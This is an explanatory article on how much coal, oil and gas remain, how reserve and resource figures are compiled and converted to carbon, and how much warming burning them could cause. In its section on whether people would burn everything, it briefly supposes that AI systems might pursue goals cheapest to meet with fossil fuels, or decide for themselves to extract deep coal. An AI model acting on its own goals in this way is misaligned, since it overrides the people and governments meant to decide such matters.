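# How much fossil fuel is left, and what the total implies for extreme warming and recovery from collapse

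## What the official inventories count

Fossil fuels (coal, oil and natural gas) made up 86% of the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). How much remains underground is uncertain. The largest estimates from geological surveys, energy agencies and trade journals are more than ten times the smallest, mostly because they define the total differently. Some count only fuel that a company could sell at a profit today, while others add fuel that geologists merely think is there.

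Two arguments about catastrophe depend on these totals. The first is that the amount of fuel people can extract limits how far burning it could heat the planet. The second is that using up the easily mined coal could leave the survivors of a collapse of civilization unable to industrialize again. A larger stock would allow more warming, but it would also make recovery easier if enough of it were shallow coal, so the choice of total matters a good deal to both arguments.

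### Reserves, resources and the McKelvey box

The in-place amount is all the fuel in a deposit. Nobody gets all of it out, because some oil clings to the pores of the rock and miners leave pillars of coal to hold up the roof. The recovery factor is the share producers can extract. An oilfield with 10 billion barrels in place and a recovery factor of 35% will yield 3.5 billion barrels. The factor can be very low for deep coal.

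Proved (or "proven") reserves are known deposits that engineers are reasonably certain can be extracted at today's prices with today's technology. Resources are known deposits that nobody can now extract profitably, plus undiscovered deposits that geologists think may exist. Some compilers include reserves in their resources figure, which often causes confusion when people add or compare totals.

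Geologists usually illustrate the distinction between reserves and resources with the McKelvey box, a diagram that Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey set out in the early 1970s. The box is a rectangle representing all the deposits of a fuel. Geological certainty falls from left to right, from deposits that companies have drilled and measured, through deposits that geologists infer from nearby evidence, to deposits that no one has found. Economic feasibility falls from top to bottom. Reserves occupy the top left corner, where the fuel is well known and worth extracting, and resources in the narrower sense fill the rest.

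Reserves grow when exploration confirms more fuel in the ground, or when a higher price or a cheaper technique makes more of it profitable to extract. They shrink when the price falls, so a country can lose reserves without burning any fuel.

American shale shows how a new technique can turn resources into reserves by lowering the cost of extraction. Geologists had long known that shale, a dense, fine-grained rock, held gas, but the gas flowed to a well too slowly to pay for the drilling. Companies then learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with fluid under high pressure. US gas production rose from 740 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 1,074 billion in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and the country went from a major importer to a large exporter.

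Reserves in a single old field can also grow as engineers raise its recovery factor. Parker and Mainelli (2024), in *What happens if we 'burn all the carbon'?*, give the example of Forties, a large oilfield in the North Sea. In 1970 the estimate of recoverable oil was 1.8 billion barrels, and BP expected production to stop in the 1990s. BP sold the field in 2003, when it estimated that 144 million barrels remained. Forties had produced 2.64 billion barrels by 2010. The buyer, Apache, was still pumping in 2023 and had by then produced nearly 300 million barrels itself.

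### Who publishes which figures

For decades the standard source was the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which the oil company BP started in 1952 and handed to the Energy Institute, a professional body in London, in 2023. Robin Mills, who runs the consultancy Qamar Energy, pointed out in The National's *Oil reserves* (2024) that the review's reserves figures for oil, gas and coal dated from 2020 and seemed unlikely to be updated. The 2026 edition has tables of production, trade and prices for the three fuels, but it gives reserves only for minerals such as rare earths. According to the notes to a third-party map dataset built on that edition, *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy*, the fuel reserves were missing because the method and timing of their calculation were under review, so the dataset's compiler used the 2020 figures.

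Other bodies still publish inventories. OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, publishes oil and gas reserves every year, and Gapminder's *Known Reserves of Oil and Gas* shows OPEC's series alongside BP's. The *Oil and Gas Journal*, a trade magazine, keeps its own country-by-country count. Germany's geological survey (BGR) publishes both reserves and resources for coal, oil and gas; its December 2024 update, BGR (2024), contains data for 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich importing countries, includes its own table in its annual *World Energy Outlook*.

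| Compiler | Data year | Quantity | Coal (billion tonnes) | Oil (billion barrels) | Gas (trillion cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, now Energy Institute | 2020 | Proved reserves | 1,074 | 1,732 | 188 |
| OPEC | 2023 | Proved reserves | not covered | 1,570 | 206 |
| IEA | 2024 | Proven reserves | 1,074 | 1,756 | 224 |
| IEA | 2024 | Technically recoverable resources | 20,776 | 6,161 | 792 |

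The IEA rows come from *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The agency has since published *World Energy Outlook 2026*; the totals hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. "Technically recoverable" resources are those that could be extracted with today's techniques at any cost, so they include the reserves. The IEA bases its supply models on these resources rather than on the better-known reserves, but warns that the estimates are very uncertain. Resources are about three and a half times reserves for oil and gas, and nineteen times reserves for coal, even with Antarctic coal excluded.

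The similar figures in the reserves rows are not independent measurements. The IEA lists BGR, the Energy Institute and the *Oil and Gas Journal* among its sources, and BP's coal series drew on BGR's work. The overlap is visible in the coal figures, where the IEA's 1,074 billion tonnes for 2024 is the same number that BP published for 2020, although the world burned roughly 8 billion tonnes in each of the years between. For oil, BP's total and OPEC's differ by some 160 billion barrels, but that is about the size of Canada's oil sands, which OPEC largely leaves out, so the two disagree less than their totals suggest.

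### From energy to carbon

Coal is measured in tonnes, oil in barrels and gas in cubic metres, so comparing them requires a common unit. For climate purposes that unit is the mass of carbon in the fuel, in billions of tonnes (GtC). The calculation converts each quantity to energy first and then to carbon, because the carbon released per unit of energy varies much less than the carbon in a tonne of coal, which depends on the coal's water and ash content.

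Hard coal (anthracite and bituminous coal) contains about 25.8 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule of energy, oil about 20 and natural gas about 15.3. The gas figure comes from the Energy Institute's factor of 56.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule 44, so 1 GtC makes about 3.66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and dividing 56.1 by 3.66 gives 15.3.

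An exajoule (EJ) is a billion gigajoules. For scale, 1,000 EJ of hard coal contains more energy than the world used from all sources in 2025, which was just over 600 EJ.

1,000 EJ = 10¹² gigajoules
10¹² gigajoules × 25.8 kg = 25.8 × 10¹² kg, or about 26 GtC

Burning that coal would release about 94 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same energy from gas would release about 56 billion.

Physical quantities of fuel must first be converted to energy. By the Energy Institute's conversion factors, 40 million tonnes of hard coal or about 95 million tonnes of brown coal (lignite and sub-bituminous coal) contain one exajoule (EJ), and a billion cubic metres of gas contains 0.036 EJ. A barrel of oil contains about 5.7 gigajoules. That works out to roughly 0.65 tonnes of carbon in a tonne of hard coal, 0.11 tonnes in a barrel of oil and 0.55 tonnes in a thousand cubic metres of gas. Brown coal has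 about 27 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, or a little under 0.3 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal.

Applying these factors to BP's reserves for 2020 gives about 580 GtC in coal, 200 in oil and 100 in gas, or 880 GtC in total. The IEA's reserves come to about 900 GtC. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used BGR's totals: about 900 GtC of reserves, of which 63% is coal, and about 12,360 GtC of resources, of which 93% is coal. BGR does not count reserves as part of resources, so the two add up to about 13,260 GtC. The same conversion gives roughly 13,100 GtC for the IEA's resources. For scale, the world's energy-related emissions in 2025 contained just under 10 GtC.

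The resources hold nearly fourteen times as much carbon as the reserves, and coal accounts for almost all of the difference. About 11,500 GtC of BGR's resources is coal that is unprofitable to mine today or still undiscovered. Oil and gas resources together hold less than 900 GtC. Arguments that burning "all the fossil fuel in the ground" would make the planet very hot therefore depend mostly on that coal.

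Parker and Mainelli calculate that burning the proven reserves of 2022 alone would release 4,777 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 1,300 GtC, even after deducting fuel that goes into products such as fertilizer and bitumen. That is over 400 GtC more than the standard conversions give for the same reserves, and the excess comes from the inputs Parker and Mainelli used.

The larger part, about 250 GtC, comes from coal. Parker and Mainelli assume that hard coal is 90% carbon by weight and brown coal 60%. But the coal in a reserves table is mostly ordinary bituminous coal, weighed with its water and ash. At 25 gigajoules per tonne, such coal is closer to 65% carbon. Ninety per cent is reasonable for pure anthracite with the water and ash removed.

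The rest comes from adding unconventional oil and gas to BP's totals. They count 423 billion barrels from oil sands twice, because BP's total already included Canada's oil sands (about 161 billion barrels) and the very heavy oil of Venezuela's Orinoco belt (about 262 billion), which together make exactly 423 billion. They also add 419 billion barrels of shale oil and 214 trillion cubic metres of shale gas, both from the US Energy Information Administration's world survey of technically recoverable shale resources. The gas figure cannot be proven reserves, since the IEA puts the world's proven reserves of all gas, including shale, at 224 trillion cubic metres.

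Parker and Mainelli call their result of 1,300 GtC a lower limit, arguing that companies book only oil they are more than 90% sure of producing and that technology keeps improving. They could well be right about what people may eventually extract, but the figure is too high by roughly half as a measure of proved reserves.

### Why reserves do not tell you when a fuel runs out

People often convert reserves into years using the reserves-to-production ratio, which is the reserves at the end of a year divided by that year's production. BP's figures for 2020 gave 54 years for oil, 49 for gas and 139 for coal. Newspapers sometimes report such numbers as if the fuels would run out after that many years.

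Dividing oil reserves by annual production does not show when oil will run out. In 1980 the world had 683 billion barrels of proved reserves, according to the BP series that Gapminder reproduces, and produced about 23 billion barrels a year. At that rate, the reserves would have lasted 30 years, until around 2010. Over the next four decades the world extracted about a trillion barrels, more than the entire reserve of 1980, yet proved reserves in 2020 stood at 1,732 billion because companies had added oil to them faster than they extracted it.

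The ratio of reserves to production also changes when production does. Oil production slumped in the pandemic year of 2020, which raised the ratio. Parker and Mainelli use almost the same reserves but divide by 2022 consumption, and get 47 years of conventional oil, seven fewer than the 2020 figure. The National notes that production declines gradually rather than stopping on a set date. It may also decline because demand falls. Mills expects most of the coal to stay in the ground permanently because other energy sources can replace it. BVEG, the German oil and gas producers' association, says in *Erdöl* (2025) that reserves alone cannot show how long oil will last, and that resources need to be considered as well.

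Investors used to watch a company's ratio closely because a steady fall means the company is selling its stock of fuel without replacing it.

### How far to trust the national figures

Governments self-report most of the numbers behind these totals. Listed companies must follow reporting rules and can face consequences for breaking them. Shell admitted in 2004 that it had heavily overstated its reserves, and its chief executive, Phil Watts, had to resign. No regulator oversees government ministries in the same way. The Energy Institute's *Methodology 2025* (2025) warned that its gas reserves series might not meet company reporting standards such as those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Definitions also differ. BVEG counts both certain and probable oil as reserves, a looser standard than "proved".

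Among the fossil fuels, oil has the least trusted reserve figures. In the 1980s, while OPEC was debating whether to base production quotas on reserves, several members sharply raised their declared reserves within a few years, and outside analysts have doubted the figures ever since. According to The National, governments also complained to BP when it published numbers they thought were too low. Venezuela claims the world's largest oil reserves, but most of this is Orinoco oil so thick that much of it may never be profitable, or even possible, to extract.

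Coal reserve estimates more often suffer from neglect. The US National Research Council found in 2007 that the country's estimates relied on methods unrevised since 1974 and data largely from the early 1970s, and the United States has better records than most countries. Figures collected by Parker and Mainelli show the world's hard coal reserves rising from 478 to 754 billion tonnes between 2005 and 2022, while brown coal reserves fell from 430 to 321 billion. These changes are more likely to reflect reclassification and belated surveys than major discoveries.

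These two weaknesses affect the carbon total by very different amounts. Excluding all Orinoco oil would cut BP's estimate of oil reserves by 15%, or about 30 GtC. A 15% error in BGR's estimate of coal resources would be about 1,700 GtC, nearly twice the carbon in all the world's proved reserves of coal, oil and gas.

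## How much could ever be extracted

BGR's oil and gas resources include only fuel that could be extracted, while its coal resources are an in-place amount, which counts coal in the ground whether or not it could be extracted. The IEA labels its coal resources "technically recoverable", but *Likelihood of climate change pathways under uncertainty on fossil fuel resource availability* (Capellán-Pérez, Arto and colleagues, 2016) lists the agency's 2014 coal figure as an in-place amount too. Since coal makes up 93% of the carbon in BGR's resources, the total people could ever extract depends mostly on how much of that coal they can recover.

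### Recovery factors for coal

Miners typically recover about 80% of the coal in a surface mine and 50% in an underground one, according to *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016). Surface miners recover more because they strip away the rock above the seam, so they don't need to leave pillars of coal to hold it up. Washing the coal loses a little more.

Deep, thin coal seams yield much less. Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* draws on a 2012 survey by the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner and colleagues, who noted that much of the world's hard coal lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre down. About 60% of China's coal resources are that deep. Rogner and colleagues thought miners might recover 20% of such coal overall without new extraction methods.

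Applying the two underground factors to BGR's resources gives very different totals:

12,360 GtC × 93% = 11,495 GtC of coal in place
11,495 GtC × 20% = about 2,300 GtC
11,495 GtC × 50% = about 5,700 GtC

The lower figure is more realistic because most of this coal is so deep. Even 20% may be too high, because the resources include undiscovered coal and coal that nobody is likely to mine, such as the seams under the North Sea that Britain counts in its total.

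Some climate research has ignored the question of how much fossil fuel can be extracted. Halstead gives the example of a 2015 study of the Antarctic ice sheet, in which Ricarda Winkelmann and colleagues modelled the release of up to 12,000 GtC and described this as covering the full range of available carbon.

Coal reserves have a milder version of the same problem. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argue that many reported reserves are closer to a rough count of coal in the ground than to an oil company's working inventory. When the US Geological Survey rechecked old assessments against current land use, technology and environmental rules, it found that in some regions less than half of the original reserve could be mined, and only 10% at a profit.

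### The published estimates

Few researchers have estimated the ultimately recoverable total. The table shows fuel still in the ground, in GtC. The figures for Mohr and for Capellán-Pérez and colleagues were converted from exajoules using the carbon factors given earlier.

| Estimate | Coal | Oil and gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohr and colleagues, low | 200 | 430 | 630 |
| Mohr and colleagues, best guess | 400 | 750 | 1,160 |
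| Mohr and colleagues, high | 660 | 1,150 | 1,810 |
| Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, with Halstead's additions | under 400 | about 800 | 1,200 |
| Capellán-Pérez and colleagues, mean | 900 | 750 | 1,650 |
| Welsby and colleagues | 2,050 | 810 | 2,860 |

Most of the estimates put oil and gas at 750 to 810 GtC, while the coal estimates differ by a factor of ten. The oil and gas estimates agree partly because Capellán-Pérez and colleagues took their figures for unconventional oil and gas from Mohr.

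Steve Mohr and colleagues (2015) published low, best-guess and high cases. Halstead gives their totals as 1,040, 1,580 and 2,500 GtC, well above the figures in the table. The most likely reason is that Halstead's totals include fuel already burned, whereas Capellán-Pérez and colleagues list only what remains. Fossil fuels and cement had released about 430 GtC by 2017, which is close to the gap between the two sets of figures in the low and best-guess cases, but explains only part of the gap of nearly 700 GtC in the high case. If this explanation is right, Mohr's best guess for the remaining fuel is closer to 1,200 GtC than 1,600.

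The largest total comes from *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5 °C world*, a 2021 study by Welsby, Price and colleagues of how much fuel must stay in the ground to meet that temperature limit. The study counts all technically recoverable resources, and Halstead puts its total for coal, oil and gas at 2,860 GtC. The coal alone contains about 2,050 GtC, equivalent to 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It weighs roughly 4,100 billion tonnes, about what a 20% recovery factor would give if applied to the IEA's coal resources.

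Ritchie and Dowlatabadi take a much stricter view of coal. They argue that long-range studies should count only assessed reserves, which hold less than 400 GtC, and then reduce those by regional recovery factors. Halstead combines their view of coal with BGR's data to reach 1,200 GtC.

Capellán-Pérez and colleagues treat the spread of published estimates as a probability distribution. Their mean for recoverable coal is 35,047 EJ, with a standard deviation of 45,060 EJ. Since the amount of coal cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean indicates that a few huge estimates are pulling the average up. They fed these distributions into GCAM, a model of the world economy and energy system, along with three possible curves for how costs rise as extraction proceeds. The model's emissions from 2005 to 2100 had a median of 1,147 GtC, with a 90% range of 763 to 2,197. The comparable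 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 assessment, which also assumed no new climate policy, had a median of 1,584 GtC. These probabilities mainly reflect how much earlier authors disagreed, which isn't necessarily a good guide to the geology.

Halstead says he does not have much confidence in the totals he collected. Mohr told him that the coal estimates involved many judgement calls. As Halstead understands it, much of the necessary knowledge is held by local geologists who know particular mines and do not publish it. He therefore assumes a worst case of 3,000 GtC, which is higher than every estimate in his table.

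That is a reasonable pessimistic assumption, but it isn't a physical limit. Halstead himself cites a 20% recovery factor, which would yield 2,300 GtC from BGR's coal resources. Adding BGR's reserves of all three fuels (900 GtC) and its oil and gas resources (nearly 900 GtC) brings the total to about 4,000 GtC. This would require extracting a fifth of even the undiscovered coal, so 4,000 GtC is probably too high as a forecast.

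### Does coal get cheaper as people mine it?

Many of the higher estimates of usable coal go back to a 1997 assessment by Rogner. It contains a hypothesis, which Ritchie and Dowlatabadi call "learning by extracting", that companies get better at extracting a fuel as they extract it, so costs fall and poorer deposits become worth exploiting. Resources then keep turning into reserves, and reserves keep pace with production. On this view, the whole resource is a fair guide to what people could eventually use.

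Shale gas fits the hypothesis well. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues compare Rogner's 1997 figures with the 2012 survey and find that estimated reserves of unconventional gas grew to between 2.5 and 8.4 times their 1997 level. Over the same period, estimated coal reserves shrank to between 41% and 50% of their 1997 level.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi base their argument on that contrast. Coal prices and production both doubled after 2000. The hypothesis predicts that reserves grow under those conditions, but hard coal reserves fell by about 15%. Mining accounts for up to 80% of the net fall, and they attribute the rest to better information, stricter definitions and changes in technology. Modern mining machines are large and work best in thick, simple seams, so mechanization made some coal cheaper to mine but removed thin or complex seams from the reserves. It contributed to a 90% cut in Germany's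 assessed reserves. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi compare counting all coal resources as future fuel to counting the oceans as drinking water because desalination exists.

The reserves figures are too weak a test to support this argument. In the series that Parker and Mainelli collected, hard coal reserves rose by more than half between 2005 and 2022, probably because of reclassification. If new definitions can raise the total that much, an earlier fall doesn't show that coal was becoming harder to mine. Prices are ambiguous too, since booming demand can raise them even while mining becomes more efficient. Halstead points out that fossil fuel prices have stayed within the same order of magnitude for more than a century. He thinks this is because better technology roughly offsets the exhaustion of the best deposits. If so, some resources could become reserves, but his explanation gives no reason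 to expect that most will.

Underground coal gasification is the main candidate for reaching the deep coal. Engineers drill wells into a seam and set it alight, heating it to between 500 and 900°C. The coal turns into a mixture of gases, including methane, hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Other wells bring the gases to the surface, so no one has to go down a mine. A breakthrough in the technique could expand coal reserves by up to 300%, according to a 1985 estimate.

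Underground coal gasification was first proposed in 1868, but it has never become a commercial way of extracting deep coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi report that most of the few dozen trials since the early twentieth century lasted only days or weeks, and that most test sites were less than a few hundred metres deep, where ordinary mining works better. Soviet projects recovered less than 60% of the coal's heating value, and less than 40% after subtracting the energy used by the process. A Spanish pilot at 600 metres in 1997 ended in an explosion after the ground shifted. Elsewhere, gasification polluted groundwater for years.

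Ritchie and Dowlatabadi conclude that a scenario that includes this technology might as well include nuclear fusion. A century of failure doesn't prove that the coal technology will never work, and shale gas also looked unpromising for a long time. But the comparison with fusion is fair in one respect, because a forecast that assumes a breakthrough in coal extraction should also allow for breakthroughs in coal's competitors.

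### What climate scenarios assume about coal

This dispute affects the plausibility of SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario widely used in climate research. In that scenario, people burn another 2,200 GtC by 2100, and coal use grows greatly. That fits within Welsby's total but is nearly twice the 1,200 GtC that Halstead derives from Ritchie and Dowlatabadi. An extended version runs to 2500 and reaches 5,000 GtC, more than any estimate in the table. On BGR's figures, that would require extracting about 28% of all coal resources on top of every other fuel.

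The large coal supply comes from Rogner's 1997 assessment. SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5, a scenario from the MESSAGE energy model that used about 40,000 EJ of coal this century. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi put hard coal reserves at 15,300 EJ. According to *Fossil Fuel Reserves and Resources* in the MESSAGE documentation, the model starts from Rogner's figure of 259,000 EJ of coal. It makes between 92,000 and 243,000 EJ (2,400 to 6,300 GtC) available, depending on which of three storylines about society it is modelling.

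MESSAGE was not unusual. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi examined 223 scenarios without new climate policy from the IPCC's 2014 assessment. In all of them, total coal use by 2100 exceeded reserves, and in 60 per cent it was more than twice the reserves.

Less coal would not necessarily mean much lower emissions. When Ritchie and Dowlatabadi limited RCP8.5 to existing coal reserves and kept its energy demand unchanged, other sources had to supply 27,000 EJ. Using gas for this cut the century's emissions by only 15%, compared with about 30% for renewables.

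The newest scenarios are for CMIP7, the current round of a project in which the world's climate modelling groups run the same experiments. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible. A new High scenario, designed to be "as high as plausible", replaces SSP5-8.5 at the top of the range. The High scenario stays below the highest scenario of earlier sets during this century, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of modelling groups.

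Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. These are reasons to expect lower demand for fossil fuels, so the new ceiling doesn't establish how much coal people could extract. The team that produced the High scenario used GCAM, and an older release of that model had nearly 264,000 EJ of coal available by default. If the current release is similar, a shortage of coal does not limit the scenario's emissions.

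### Would people burn everything they could extract?

At today's emissions it would take about 300 years to burn 3,000 GtC. Halstead, writing in 2022, considers two ways it might happen.

One possibility is that decarbonization stalls indefinitely. Steel, cement and long-distance transport are hard to run on electricity, and local opposition could slow the spread of wind and solar power. Regulation could hold back new technologies as it did nuclear power, or a war between great powers could end cooperation on climate. Halstead doubts that any of this would lead people to burn all the remaining fossil fuels. Reaching the deep coal would take dramatic progress in mining technology while low-carbon technology, which already gets far more support, failed to improve. If all technology stagnated instead, miners would exhaust the easy deposits, and costs would rise until mining stopped.

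Halstead's rough model puts the probability of this route at 1 in 500,000. It assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning everything if technology stagnates. A reviewer thought 1 in 100 more plausible, which would raise the result to about 1 in 50,000. Both figures rest mostly on judgement. The result also depends heavily on what counts as "everything". Without advanced coal extraction, Halstead puts the recoverable total at about 1,200 GtC, and he cites a forecast giving a 1–5% chance that emissions by 2100 will follow a scenario that exceeds this total.

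The other route is explosive economic growth driven by AI. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, new ideas would no longer depend on the number of people. Standard growth models then predict growth of more than 10% a year, and energy use could soar. Halstead takes this possibility seriously but thinks such growth would probably also make clean energy cheap. Rich countries have already cut emissions while growing, and a much richer world could afford to do more. The fuel would still be burned only if governments remained unwilling to pay for cleaner energy and unable to coordinate, or if AI systems pursued goals that were cheapest to meet with fossil fuels.

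His argument about stagnation doesn't apply to this case, because rapid progress could also solve the problems of deep coal extraction. Whether the coal stayed in the ground would then depend on its price relative to the alternatives and on what governments, or the AI systems themselves, decided.

Current demand points to neither extreme. The IEA expects coal use to grow by 1.2% in 2026 to a record, and perhaps to rise again in 2027 if the Strait of Hormuz stays closed, according to a summary by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal, *IEA’s Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). The agency expects demand to peak before 2030 and then decline gradually to 2035, as the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources reports in *IEA*. Halstead noted that after 2019 the agency dropped its scenario based on current policies because the world was changing too quickly for it to be useful. The latest outlook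 includes the scenario again, as the IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026) shows.

A forecast to 2035 shows how far the world is from the coal boom in SSP5-8.5, though it is little help in predicting the next three centuries. Burning coal now releases a little over 4 GtC a year. If that rate held until 2100 instead of declining, the total would be about 300 GtC, roughly half the carbon in today's coal reserves.

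## How much warming the fuel could cause

Climate scientists can turn a quantity of carbon into an approximate amount of warming with one multiplication. The multiplier is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), the warming caused by each 1,000 GtC that people emit as carbon dioxide:

warming = TCRE × cumulative carbon

The IPCC's 2021 assessment puts the TCRE at 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC, with a 66% chance that the true value lies between 1.0 and 2.3°C. Its previous assessment gave a wider range, 0.8 to 2.5°C. The table applies the newer values to four of the totals from earlier sections.

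| Carbon burned (GtC) | What the total represents | Central estimate | 66% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | BGR's reserves | 1.5°C | 0.9–2.1°C |
| 1,200 | Halstead's recoverable total without new coal technology | 2.0°C | 1.2–2.8°C |
| 3,000 | Halstead's worst case | 5.0°C | 3.0–6.9°C |
| 12,360 | BGR's resources | 20.4°C | 12.4–28.4°C |

This warming would add to the roughly 1.4°C that has already happened, and the estimate excludes methane and other greenhouse gases. Burning the reserves would therefore take the planet to about 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Even the 1,300 GtC that Parker and Mainelli attribute to proven reserves would add only 2.1°C. The rule does not hold for the last row of the table because of how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

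### Why the line is straight, and where it may bend

Carbon dioxide has a logarithmic effect on temperature, meaning that each doubling of its concentration causes about the same warming. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm) warms the planet about as much as going from 560 to 1,120. On its own, this would make each extra tonne of carbon cause less warming than the one before.

Halstead explains that two other changes have the opposite effect. Oceans and land currently absorb about 55% of the carbon dioxide people emit, but they absorb a smaller share as emissions accumulate. The ocean also takes up less heat as it warms. In climate models, these changes roughly cancel the logarithmic effect, so warming rises in proportion to total emissions.

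The cancellation may not continue indefinitely. The IPCC has high confidence in the linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming up to 1,500 GtC, and medium confidence up to 3,000 GtC. BGR's estimate of fossil fuel resources is four times the higher figure.

At very high totals, each extra tonne of carbon should cause less warming, because warming rises with the logarithm of the CO2 concentration. Halstead gives concentrations of about 1,600 ppm after burning 3,000 GtC and just over 5,000 ppm after burning more than 10,000 GtC. Those are about 2.5 and 4.2 doublings of the pre-industrial 280 ppm, so more than three times the carbon produces only about two thirds more doublings. At 3°C per doubling, the IPCC's central estimate, 4.2 doublings would eventually cause between 12 and 13°C of warming, while a linear relationship between emissions and warming gives 16.5°C for 10,000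 GtC.

That calculation assumes that every doubling has the same effect. *Climate Response and Sensitivity* (2022) points out that the warming from a doubling depends on the starting climate, so multiplying one value by the number of doublings may give the wrong total. Some evidence suggests that a hotter planet is more sensitive. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a burst of warming 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by about 5°C while carbon dioxide increased by 70 to 100%. That implies at least 5°C per doubling. The IPCC also cites an analysis of ten recent climate models in which seven became more sensitive as they warmed.

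*A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) also says that stronger feedbacks could make high emissions cause more warming than the straight-line TCRE relationship predicts. The paper examines a possible jump to a stable climate about 10°C hotter than today's. The straight line could therefore be too high or too low for very large totals, and the error could be large.

### What the models found at 5,000 and 12,000 GtC

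In *The climate response to five trillion tonnes of carbon* (2016), Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues tested whether warming keeps rising linearly with total emissions. They used four Earth system models, which simulate the carbon cycle along with the atmosphere and ocean, and followed a very high emissions path until the total reached 5,000 GtC. In the models, carbon dioxide alone warmed the planet by 6.4 to 9.5°C and the Arctic by 14.7 to 19.5°C. The IPCC's central TCRE gives 8.3°C of global warming for the same total, so the relationship stayed roughly linear, whereas some simpler models had shown warming falling below the line. The main reservation is that 5,000 GtC exceeds every estimate of recoverable fuel.

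Winkelmann and colleagues modelled the Antarctic ice sheet over 10,000 years for emissions of up to 12,000 GtC. They found that 10,000 GtC would leave Antarctica almost free of ice, and that sea level would rise by an average of more than 3 metres a century during the first thousand years. Warming in their highest scenarios reached about 10 to 12°C, much less than the 16 to 20°C expected if warming rose in a straight line with emissions.

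Halstead's objection that people could not extract that much fuel matters less for the study's lower scenarios. Winkelmann and colleagues also found that another 600 to 800 GtC would destabilize the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the reserves contain more than that.

A climate physicist ignored both limits in a talk at a 2019 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The speaker extended the line on an IPCC chart from 2,500 GtC, where it stopped, to 9,500 GtC, an estimate of all the fuel that might be worth burning. A published summary of the talk reported that burning that much would cause 20 to 30°C of warming. After a reader pointed to the Antarctic study, the speaker replied that the figures were rough calculations and that a linear model was unreliable at such temperatures. The summary's author then removed the graph.

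Using 9,500 GtC was probably a bigger mistake than assuming that warming rises in a straight line with emissions. At the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne of carbon emitted (TCRE), 9,500 GtC would cause about 16°C of warming and 3,000 GtC would cause 5°C. The speaker's range requires 2.1 to 3.2°C per 1,000 GtC, which is higher than the IPCC's value partly because the original chart included warming from other gases.

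### How Halstead gets to 7°C

Halstead estimates that burning 3,000 GtC would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.5°C. A linear relationship between emissions and warming gives only 5°C and 6.9°C, respectively, for the same fuel.

The difference seems to arise because he applied the rule to about 4,200 GtC, some 1,200 GtC more than the remaining fuel. Dividing 7°C by the central TCRE of 1.65 gives roughly that total, as does dividing 9.6°C (his more exact upper figure) by the high value of 2.3. About 460 GtC of the excess is carbon already released from fossil fuels and cement, since he measures warming from pre-industrial times. The rest is probably an allowance for deforestation and for gases such as methane, both of which he says an estimate should include. The 1 in 6 follows from the IPCC's range. If there is a 66% chance that the TCRE lies inside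 that range, there is about a 17% chance that it lies above.

This method gives a reasonable rough estimate. Scaling the results of Tokarska and colleagues down to 3,460 GtC, the worst case plus past emissions, gives 4.4 to 6.6°C from carbon dioxide alone, so 7°C from all gases is plausible. The allowance for other gases is the weakest part of the estimate. Methane lasts only about ten years in the air, so its contribution depends on emissions at the time, and burning this much fuel would probably take centuries.

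Halstead thinks people could reach fossil fuels containing 1,200 GtC without underground coal gasification, and his central estimate is that burning them would cause 3.5°C of warming. The IPCC gives a similar figure, 3.6°C by 2100, for a scenario with about 1,500 GtC of emissions. The worst case is therefore about 3.5°C warmer if miners can eventually reach the deep coal than if they can't.

### Clouds and the runaway greenhouse

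A limit on fuel would be most reassuring if it kept the planet below thresholds where warming suddenly gets much worse. Halstead considers the breakup of low clouds the most worrying of these. Decks of stratocumulus cloud over the subtropical oceans reflect a lot of sunlight, and they persist because their tops lose heat to space. More greenhouse gas in the air above slows that loss. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel, the decks broke up at about 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C to the earlier 5°C of warming.

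The threshold is uncertain. When Schneider and colleagues let the sinking of air above the clouds weaken as the planet warmed, the clouds broke up at 1,400 ppm or 2,200 ppm, depending on how much the sinking weakened. The model's shallow ocean made the extra warming arrive too fast, within about a month. Schneider told Halstead that years to decades would be more realistic.

Climate scientists disagree about whether any of this would happen. The IPCC sees no sign of such an instability in the past 65 million years, except possibly during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum. But temperature records from that time have a resolution of about 4,000 years, so a century-long jump would not be recognizable in them.

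A hot enough planet could enter a runaway greenhouse, in which water vapour traps heat and warming continues until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,300°C. A moist greenhouse, in which the planet slowly loses its water to space, would probably come first, at an average surface temperature of about 67°C, compared with Earth's current 15°C or so.

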